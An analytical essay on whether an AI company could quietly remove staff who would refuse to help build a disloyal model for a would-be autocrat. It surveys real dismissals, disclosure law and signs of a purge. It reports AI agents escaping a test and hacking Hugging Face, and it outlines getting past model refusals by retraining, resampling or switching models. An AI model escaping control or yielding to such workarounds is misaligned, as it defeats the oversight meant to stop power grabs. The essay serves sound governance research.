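Suppose a secret project needs forty engineers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The leader can expect about four refusals, and the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9^40, or 1.5 per cent. He would have to identify those who would refuse and remove them without alarming the rest. If AI does most of the work and he needs only five engineers, there is a 59 per cent chance that nobody refuses and he has no one to purge.

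As with the commanders, real engineers' decisions would not be independent. The calculation also leaves out the leader's advantage of being able to choose his five from the original forty. The other thirty-five could keep their jobs and never hear of the project. He may prefer this to dismissing them, since a dismissed engineer could reveal anything they know.

If copies of one model do the work of those thirty-five, their refusals are no longer independent. The copies share the same training, so they will tend to respond alike, like the five commanders in the earlier example. A model that reliably refuses could therefore stop the whole project. But instead of dismissing dozens of people, the leader could remove every refusal at once by having the model retrained, using a version without safeguards, or switching to another company's model.

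The leader can also keep asking. If a model wrongly complies with a disguised request 5 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, twenty attempts give him a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A general who received the same improper request twenty times would remember, and might tell someone. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the pattern would appear only in the company's logs, and someone independent of the leader would have to read them to report it.

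For now, people are still needed to change a model, so the training staff have another chance to refuse. If AI takes over that job too, the current model would have to refuse to help build a disloyal successor. Forethought recommends training models to do this, but admits that building a disloyal model is hard to distinguish from legitimate research, because safety researchers also build deceptive models to learn how to detect them. It suggests, among other things, that models help with such work only after several people have approved it. Those people could then refuse much as an officer could, so a leader planning to seize power would have a reason to choose them for their loyalty.

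## Have objecting AI staff been removed so far, and how soon did the public learn of it?

AI companies have dismissed staff who objected to their research, customers or handling of safety, but nobody has shown that any of these dismissals was preparation for a seizure of power. Usually the company said the employee had broken a rule, and the employee disputed this or called it a pretext. Most of the known dismissals became public within days. The employee's account sometimes took longer to come out, and for more than a year OpenAI hid its terms for silencing departing staff.

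### Google and Microsoft

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and Gebru announced on Twitter that the company had fired her. Google's head of AI said the paper had ignored relevant research.

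Mitchell then searched her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She announced her dismissal herself the same day.

Later dismissals at Google and Microsoft followed open protests. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The protest organisers soon put the total at about 50. Google said the protesters had occupied offices and stopped colleagues from working, while the organisers said some of those dismissed had only been watching. In April 2025 Microsoft removed two engineers who had interrupted its anniversary celebrations to protest against the Israeli military's use of its technology. One of them had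 already given notice. Microsoft dismissed four more after further protests that August.

Like Changarnier in Paris, the protesters had objected in public before they lost their jobs. They objected to a customer, and few of them seem to have been in a position to stop the work. Their cases show that a large company will dismiss dozens of people within days for open disobedience, but they show little about how it would treat a quiet refusal by someone it needed.

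### Leaks and silence at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The company accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

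The press reported the dismissal that month, but Aschenbrenner's fuller account came out only in June. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo on weaknesses in OpenAI's security, and that the company officially warned him for sharing it with the board. Before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety, his team's "loyalty" to the company and what he had done when the board removed Altman. By his account, the company then told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

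If this account is accurate, OpenAI asked an employee something close to what Yoon reportedly asked Admiral Kim, and the public learned of it within about two months instead of eighteen. But the account is one man's version of private conversations. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to ask about loyalty, because it was investigating a leak only months after its staff and board had fought over who should run the company.

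On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned over safety in April, refused and was therefore free to talk. Altman said he had not known about the threat to take people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, which he had signed, that gave OpenAI the power to take them. OpenAI soon released most former staff from the promise.

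These terms had therefore been hidden from the public for at least thirteen months, although everyone who signed knew about them. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan later asked OpenAI how it protected whistleblowers, citing a discrepancy between Altman's public comments and reports of the company's actions.

Another dismissal became public after about a month. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. The company dismissed her in early January 2026, saying that she had discriminated against a male colleague, and the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal on 10 February. Beiermeister called the allegation false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She had objected to a legal product, so even if OpenAI dismissed her for objecting, she was not a potential refuser in the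 sense used here.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

The dismissals that come closest to a purge are those of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI. In July 2026, hundreds of the company's AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked the software company Hugging Face. Two of the three helped investigate, and Korbak was also the technical contact for outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study whether people can keep control of AI.

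Balesni's main objection concerned how future models would reason. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and OpenAI's staff used this record to reconstruct what the agents had done. Over the summer, staff at several companies discussed designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in a company channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

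On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique of this kind. OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

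The researchers say that OpenAI gave them nothing in writing and told each something different. Korbak wrote that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. She had also opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

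OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that the company has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any outside OpenAI.

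OpenAI's concern for secrecy was probably genuine. Competitors would value the design of its best model, and Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, also told its own staff not to share model architectures with METR. But this concern doesn't explain why OpenAI gave the researchers no written reasons, or why an email mishap led to a dismissal on the same day as two cases about Signal. Because the messages disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can prove what they included or left out. Balesni said that part of him wished the whole thing had been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

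Their opinions alone can't explain why OpenAI chose these three. The researchers say nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Balesni and Korbak stood out because they were in regular contact with outsiders who were checking the company's work. Nobody has reported that OpenAI asked any of the three to do something illegal. But their skills would matter in a power grab, since people who can read a model's reasoning are among those most likely to notice a secret loyalty.

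The public learned of these dismissals almost immediately. The Free Press Journal dates them to 1 October, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) dates the Journal's first report to the same day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация* points out that the report did not name the researchers. They published their own account on 8 October, so for a week the main public explanation was the company's. With their account they published a letter warning OpenAI's safety committees that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

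*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but a company does not have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress.

### Why the charge is so often about information

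Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, Balesni and Korbak all lost their jobs over the handling of information, and OpenAI's public case against Wang was the same. Employees usually have to collect documents to prove that something is wrong, and they have to talk to somebody to get a second opinion. A strict confidentiality rule will therefore catch objectors as well as people who sell secrets or gossip with reporters. An outsider who hears only that someone broke the rule can't tell which kind of person the company dismissed.

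American companies have less need to look for misconduct than Fujimori did, because they can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason. A documented breach is still useful if the employee claims retaliation, and it gives the remaining staff an explanation. The stated reason is therefore weak evidence of the company's motive, because a company would cite a breach after a real leak and also if it wanted to remove an objector who had been careless.

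### People who left by choice, and teams that closed

Some objectors resigned without any sign that the company had pushed them out. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, both left on 14 May 2024. Leike explained within days that he left because OpenAI had starved the team of resources and had not given it the computing power it had publicly promised, as *OpenAI Exodus* recounts. OpenAI then dissolved the team. By the end of the month Altman was leading a new safety committee, whose creation Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*.

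In such a case the company gets the vacancy without dismissing anyone. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how this tends to happen at technology companies. Executives lose interest in a safety team and gradually cut its funding, and some of its members speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI dissolved two more teams this way. The first, dissolved in October 2024, advised on readiness for very capable AI, and the second, dissolved in February 2026, was called mission alignment. OpenAI called the second change routine.

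OpenAI also moved Aleksander Mądry, who had led its work on catastrophic risks, to another job in 2024. As when an officer is transferred away from his troops, there was no dismissal to report. A former senior employee told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there with any power. Miles Brundage, who led the readiness team, left that October, partly because of limits on what he could publish, he said.

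Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew much more attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face hack, and warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left and published an essay in The Atlantic calling OpenAI's safety culture broken. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change but had found this nearly impossible at the company's pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

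Even numerous departures are not always good evidence of objections. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI left within days of each other in February 2026, during what Musk described as a reorganisation. Some former employees complained to the press about the company's attitude to safety, but the two founders did not give that as their reason for leaving, so it is unclear whether they objected.

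### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A government that buys AI can also treat its developer as a refuser. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed.

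Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law had not been written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that decisions about lawful military operations belonged to the government, not a supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use a wartime production law to compel it to provide Claude without limits.

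Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

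Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind, and its main argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found the much broader ban unlawful.

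On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the risk did not have to involve hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

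The appeals court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, so the company has one ruling that the government unlawfully retaliated and another that it did not. In practice the government needed to win only once (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

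The dispute resembles a loyalty purge in that the government said it removed Anthropic because it doubted the company's cooperation. But the Pentagon demanded only lawful uses, and an army needs to know that its equipment will work in a war. Anthropic was also a weaker obstacle than a general, because its limits existed only in the contract and it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch Claude off. Any refusal during an operation would have had to come from the model's training.

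The ban on contractors showed every other AI company that it might be punished for refusing, which replacing a supplier would not have done. Seventeen former national security officials who supported a rehearing argued that no company could promise to keep its products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might bring the same penalty, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

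### How long each case took to come out

These delays run from the event until outsiders could read about it. They exclude resignations because people who resign in protest choose when to announce it.

| Case | Who first made it public | Delay for the event | Delay for the objector's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, December 2020 | Gebru | None | None |
| Mitchell, Google, February 2021 | Mitchell | None | Already public |
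| Nimbus protesters, Google, April 2024 | Google and the organisers | About a day | Already public |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | The press | Probably days | About two months |
| OpenAI's exit terms, in documents from April 2023 | Vox | At least 13 months | The same |
| Microsoft protesters, April 2025 | The protesters | About a day | Already public |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | About a month | The same |
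| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | None | A week |
| Anthropic's designation, February 2026 | Trump and Hegseth | None | Already public |

The delays look short partly because the list can include only removals that have become public. Suppose a company removes one objector a month for two years, and half of the removals become public at once while the other half take three years to come out. At the end of the two years, an outsider would know about twelve removals, all of which became public immediately, and would not know about the other twelve. The real list could have the same gap, and agreements like OpenAI's would make it larger.

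The people on the list were also unusually likely to make the news. Most were well known in their field, had already protested in public, or worked at a company that reporters were watching closely. The list would probably not include a security engineer who was unknown outside the company and agreed to stay silent in exchange for a payment.

Internal objections can stay hidden even longer than dismissals. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader did not mention these warnings.

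## Would a purge of objecting AI staff be visible in advance?

If an AI company dismissed a dozen objectors at once, newspapers would probably report it within days, as they did when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. If it moved the same people to other work one at a time, outsiders might not notice for a year. The main American and European rules on AI developers don't require a company to announce either, so outsiders rely largely on people who decide to talk.

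### How armies and developers fill their posts

The command of the troops around a capital is a named post, and governments usually publish who holds it. Bonaparte, Fujimori and Yoon all made their key appointments in public. In the United States, the Senate must also confirm the most senior officers, so legislators can question a nominee before he takes over. An outsider can therefore list the important posts and track who is appointed to them and who leaves.

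Nobody outside an AI developer has a list of the jobs that carry the power to stop a project. Managers create, merge and abolish jobs without telling the public, and titles reveal little, since OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff". The power to stop a project may not even depend on a title. One engineer may matter because she can read the training logs, and another because the company's software requires his approval to release a model. A manager can remove either power in minutes by changing a setting, while both engineers stay on the same team.

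Officers also have a rough order of succession. Peruvians who knew that order could see that Fujimori had promoted Hermoza over more senior generals. AI researchers have no comparable ranking, so an odd choice of successor is harder to spot. An army must also name at least an acting commander, but a company can leave a testing job empty or give the tests to AI agents, and may still release its models on time.

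The difference is one of degree, since armies can also reassign an officer quietly. But outsiders usually see that a general has been replaced long before they learn why, whereas they may not notice the removal of AI staff or learn the reason for it.

### What the law forces a developer to disclose

American employers must give notice of large layoffs, but the thresholds are far above the likely size of a purge. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) requires an employer with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff to the workers, the state and the local government. A layoff qualifies if, within 30 days, one site loses either 500 or more staff, or at least 50 who make up at least a third of its workforce. Closing a distinct unit also requires notice if at least 50 people lose their jobs. At an office with 3,000 staff,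 a company could lay off 499 people in a month without federal notice, provided it didn't eliminate 50 or more jobs by closing a unit.

The rule also excludes any "discharge for cause, voluntary departure, or retirement". Dismissals for mishandling information, the reason OpenAI gave in October, would not count, however many there were. Transfers generally don't count either. An employer must add up small layoffs over 90 days unless they had separate causes, so it can't avoid the rule just by spreading them out. But job losses at different sites are counted separately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. Some states, including California, set lower thresholds, though not low enough to cover twelve people.

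Listed companies must also report some departures to the Securities and Exchange Commission on a form called an 8-K. According to Weil's *Form 8 K Triggering Events* (2025), Item 5.02 of the form covers the departure of directors and certain officers, including the "named executive officers". Posner's *Reminder* explains that this includes retirement, resignation, termination and removal, and that the company's latest filing on executive pay determines who counts as a named officer. According to Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures*, companies must file the report within four business days, but the detail they give varies greatly. A head of safety's departure would be reported only if she sat on the board or was one of the few executives the rule covers. The departures of engineers who train and test the models would not be reported, and privately held developers generally don't file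 8-Ks.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering the staff whose removal would matter. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most capable models. A company that signs must write a safety framework describing how it divides responsibility for severe risks among its board, executives and teams. One way to satisfy the code is to have at least one senior executive who isn't also responsible for research or products monitor these risks. The board and executives must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities have suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

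When a company changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of approving the change. The AI Office would therefore learn quickly if a company formally abolished an independent risk post. It might not learn if the company put a more obliging person in that post, because the framework must describe responsibilities but need not name people. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

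The company must also give the AI Office a report on each covered model by about the time it puts the model on the market. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. Each report must describe the access and other resources the company gives its own evaluation teams, and any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. An official who compared successive reports might therefore see that a testing team had lost access or that agents had taken over its work. But the duty to report arises when a company sells or releases a model, so a secret project that used its model only internally could avoid it.

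According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply without following the Code, in which case the AI Office might learn less about their staff.

Three American states have passed similar laws. California's is already in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must include "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries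 out the rest. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material change, so a company might decide that moving three testers to another department does not count.

California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. A company that promised that humans would approve every release, then let AI agents do so, would risk a fine. But the company chooses what to promise, and the penalty gives it a reason to promise little about staff.

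The New York State Senate (2026) bill that amended the state's law requires a large developer to file a statement naming its major owners and three people who will answer official questions. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The bill does not require a company to name anyone else, and the state must leave the three contacts off the list it publishes. The bill also lets the regulator consider further reporting requirements, so New York could perhaps ask for staffing figures without passing another law.

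Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety duties. The signed act may differ in detail. The word "empowerment" is promising because it would let an auditor report that a head of safety had kept her title but lost her staff. However, the provision does not cover junior engineers. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

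None of these texts requires a developer to tell the public how many safety staff it employs, who can block a release, or why someone lost that power. California whistleblower law protects safety staff who report serious dangers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois law does too. Neither state's law requires the company to announce anything, and a person moved off safety work may lose part of the whistleblower protection.

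The state laws also address a different danger, catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human supervision, or evades control. A leader might use an obedient model to help close a parliament without causing such an incident.

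### What would give a purge away, and what would hide it

Informal channels have revealed more than formal ones so far. The field is small, researchers at rival companies know one another, and some reporters cover little else. Staff who resign in protest can reach a large audience within hours. Researchers also leave public traces, because papers list their authors and professional profiles show job changes. If objectors have signed an open letter under their own names, an outsider can check a year later how many still work for the company and in what roles, though a leader could also use the signatures to decide whom to remove.

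These channels work best for an event that one person can describe, and less well when each person sees only one small change with a plausible reason. A dismissed researcher knows what happened to her, but one who moves to another team in a reorganisation may not know whether the company wanted her gone, and may even welcome the move. Lost access is even harder to recognise as part of a purge, since companies often restrict access after a leak.

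Confidentiality terms like those in OpenAI's old exit agreement can also keep departing staff quiet, and staff who stay have salaries and unsold shares to lose. On a classified project, the law may forbid an engineer to say what she worked on or why she no longer works on it. The government can also withdraw her security clearance, which takes her off the project but leaves her employed. California's act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so secrecy terms in such a contract might limit what the company must publish. The government would know about the project, but that doesn't protect against a self-coup planned by the head of that government.

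Outsiders who work inside a company, as METR's staff are to do at Anthropic, might notice more, such as who had stopped coming to meetings. But they would depend on the company for access and would probably have to keep much of what they saw confidential.

### Twelve objectors at one developer

Two hypothetical cases show how much the method of removal matters. Both take place in 2029, when all the laws above should be in force, at a privately held developer with 3,000 staff. Forty of its staff run the last stage of training and the tests before release. Twelve of them have told their managers that they would refuse to build a model loyal to one person. The company has signed the EU code and updates its main model report each January and July. Its Illinois auditor reports in October, and the company publishes a redacted copy in November.

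**Hypothetical case A: twelve dismissals in a week.** In the first week of March the company dismisses all twelve, saying that they mishandled confidential documents. By the weekend several have spoken to friends or reporters, and rival companies are offering them jobs. Outsiders know who was dismissed and that they had objected, but cannot tell whether the company's stated reason is genuine. The company owes no federal layoff notice, because twelve is below the threshold and dismissals for cause don't count toward it. Regulators can learn of the dismissals from the news and start asking questions.

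In **hypothetical case B**, the company moves the twelve to other jobs between January and September, one or two each month. Nobody loses pay. One gets a promotion, another joins an understaffed product team, and a third is told that his project has ended. Agents take over the tests and run more of them than the people did.

| Observer | Case A: dismissals in March | Case B: reassignments from January to September |
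|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Within days, the names and the company's reason; soon afterwards, the objectors' account | Perhaps some changed profiles and a resignation, with no pattern unless someone compares them |
| Auditor | In October, the vacancies or replacements, and the stated grounds if the auditor asks for them | In October, a complete set of tests run by agents, and possibly a head of safety with few staff |
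| Regulator | News within days; a formal notice within five business days if the company approves a new framework | In July, a model report that should mention agents doing evaluations; confidential risk summaries every three months that need not mention staff |

A rough calculation shows why outsiders would probably miss the pattern in case B. Suppose each dismissed objector has an independent 30 per cent chance of talking to a reporter. There is then a 99 per cent chance that at least one talks and a 75 per cent chance that at least three do. Reassigned objectors have less to report and could still lose their jobs, so suppose each has only a 5 per cent chance of talking. The chance that at least one talks is still 46 per cent, but that person can only report having a new job. If a reporter needs three such accounts to suspect a purge, the chance of getting them is about 2 per cent. As with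 the commanders, independence is unrealistic, because one objector who speaks up may persuade the rest to do so, or a single threat may silence them all.

If the leader meant to act in October, the dismissals would have given about seven months' warning that something might be wrong. The reassignments would have given three months at most, and only if someone at the AI Office read the July report with this danger in mind. The audit would have been published too late to serve as a warning.

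Reassignment therefore looks better for a leader who wants secrecy, but it takes longer and leaves twelve people who distrust him inside the company, with friends on their old team. He also has to rely on the agents not to object.

An innocent company might do the same thing. If agents become better testers than people, every developer will have good reason to move its testers, including the objectors, to other work. Most such changes would be false alarms, as most replacements of generals are. An auditor would learn more by checking whether the company moved the twelve objectors before the other twenty-eight. Only someone who knew the staff's views could make that comparison, and a company has good reasons not to keep a record of those views.

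### Signs, and what would make them readable

In this table, a "blocking job" is one whose holder can stop a training run or a release.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Who can observe it now | Disclosure that would help | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objectors leave or change jobs within months | Exhaustion, better offers, a reorganisation | Colleagues; outsiders who know the names | Quarterly counts of people leaving blocking jobs, including for other jobs in the company | Small numbers can identify individuals |
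| A blocking job stays empty | Few qualified candidates | The team; perhaps an auditor | The date each vacancy began, sent to a regulator | A leak would show rivals where the company is weak |
| Testers lose access to models or logs | Tighter security after a leak | The testers and security staff; perhaps the AI Office later | A log of access changes that auditors can read | Spies would value the log |
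| Agents give approvals that people used to give | Agents are faster or better at it | The team; perhaps the AI Office later | The share of approvals that people still give | Competitors learn how far automation has gone |
| A new framework drops an approval step | The step served no purpose | Anyone, within 30 days, if the change is material | Publication of every change | Many trivial notices |
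| Leaving staff must sign stricter confidentiality terms | Secrets have become more valuable | The people who sign | Publication of the standard terms | Almost none |
| Work moves to a small closed or classified group | A government contract | The group and its customer | An auditor with a security clearance | Delay, and the customer may refuse |
| A leader asks staff whether they would follow any instruction | A clumsy leak inquiry | The person who heard the question | A private interview with the auditor on leaving a blocking job | Claims that nobody can verify |

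Staffing counts would help only if they covered a small enough group. Suppose 15 per cent of the invented company's staff leave or change jobs in a normal year. About 340 of the 3,000 would do so in nine months, and that total would often vary by about 18 by chance, so nobody would notice twelve more. Among the forty trainers and testers, four or five would normally leave or change jobs in nine months, so twelve more would stand out. But in a group of forty, colleagues could easily work out who had moved and why. Giving the figure to a regulator in confidence would reduce this problem, though the public would then have to trust the regulator to act on it.

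Staff surveys could make a purge look like an improvement. According to the EU code, one possible sign of a healthy risk culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. If the twelve objectors are uncomfortable and the other twenty-eight are not, a survey of all forty finds 70 per cent comfortable. If the twelve leave and the company doesn't replace them, the figure rises to 100 per cent. To avoid this, a survey would have to include people who had recently left the team.

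Interviews seem a better use of effort. If the auditor spoke privately to everyone who left a blocking job, including those who moved within the company, it would conduct about six interviews a year at the normal turnover rate. In case B, the auditor would have met about four of the twelve by the end of March and could have compared their accounts. The company would have to accept that some people leave angry and exaggerate. It would also worry about secrets, but the Illinois bill already lets a developer impose confidentiality on its auditor and restrict note-taking. The auditor would need permission to alert a regulator before the annual report, and the bill does not clearly give that permission.

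A register of everyone who holds a blocking job, with each change reported within days, would do more than any other disclosure to make a purge at a developer as visible as one in an army. It would not have to be public. Its main drawback is that anyone planning a purge could use it to identify whom to remove. A chief executive could find this out anyway, but it would be harder for a president, who might control the agency that kept the register. An American register might therefore be safer with a state regulator than a federal one.
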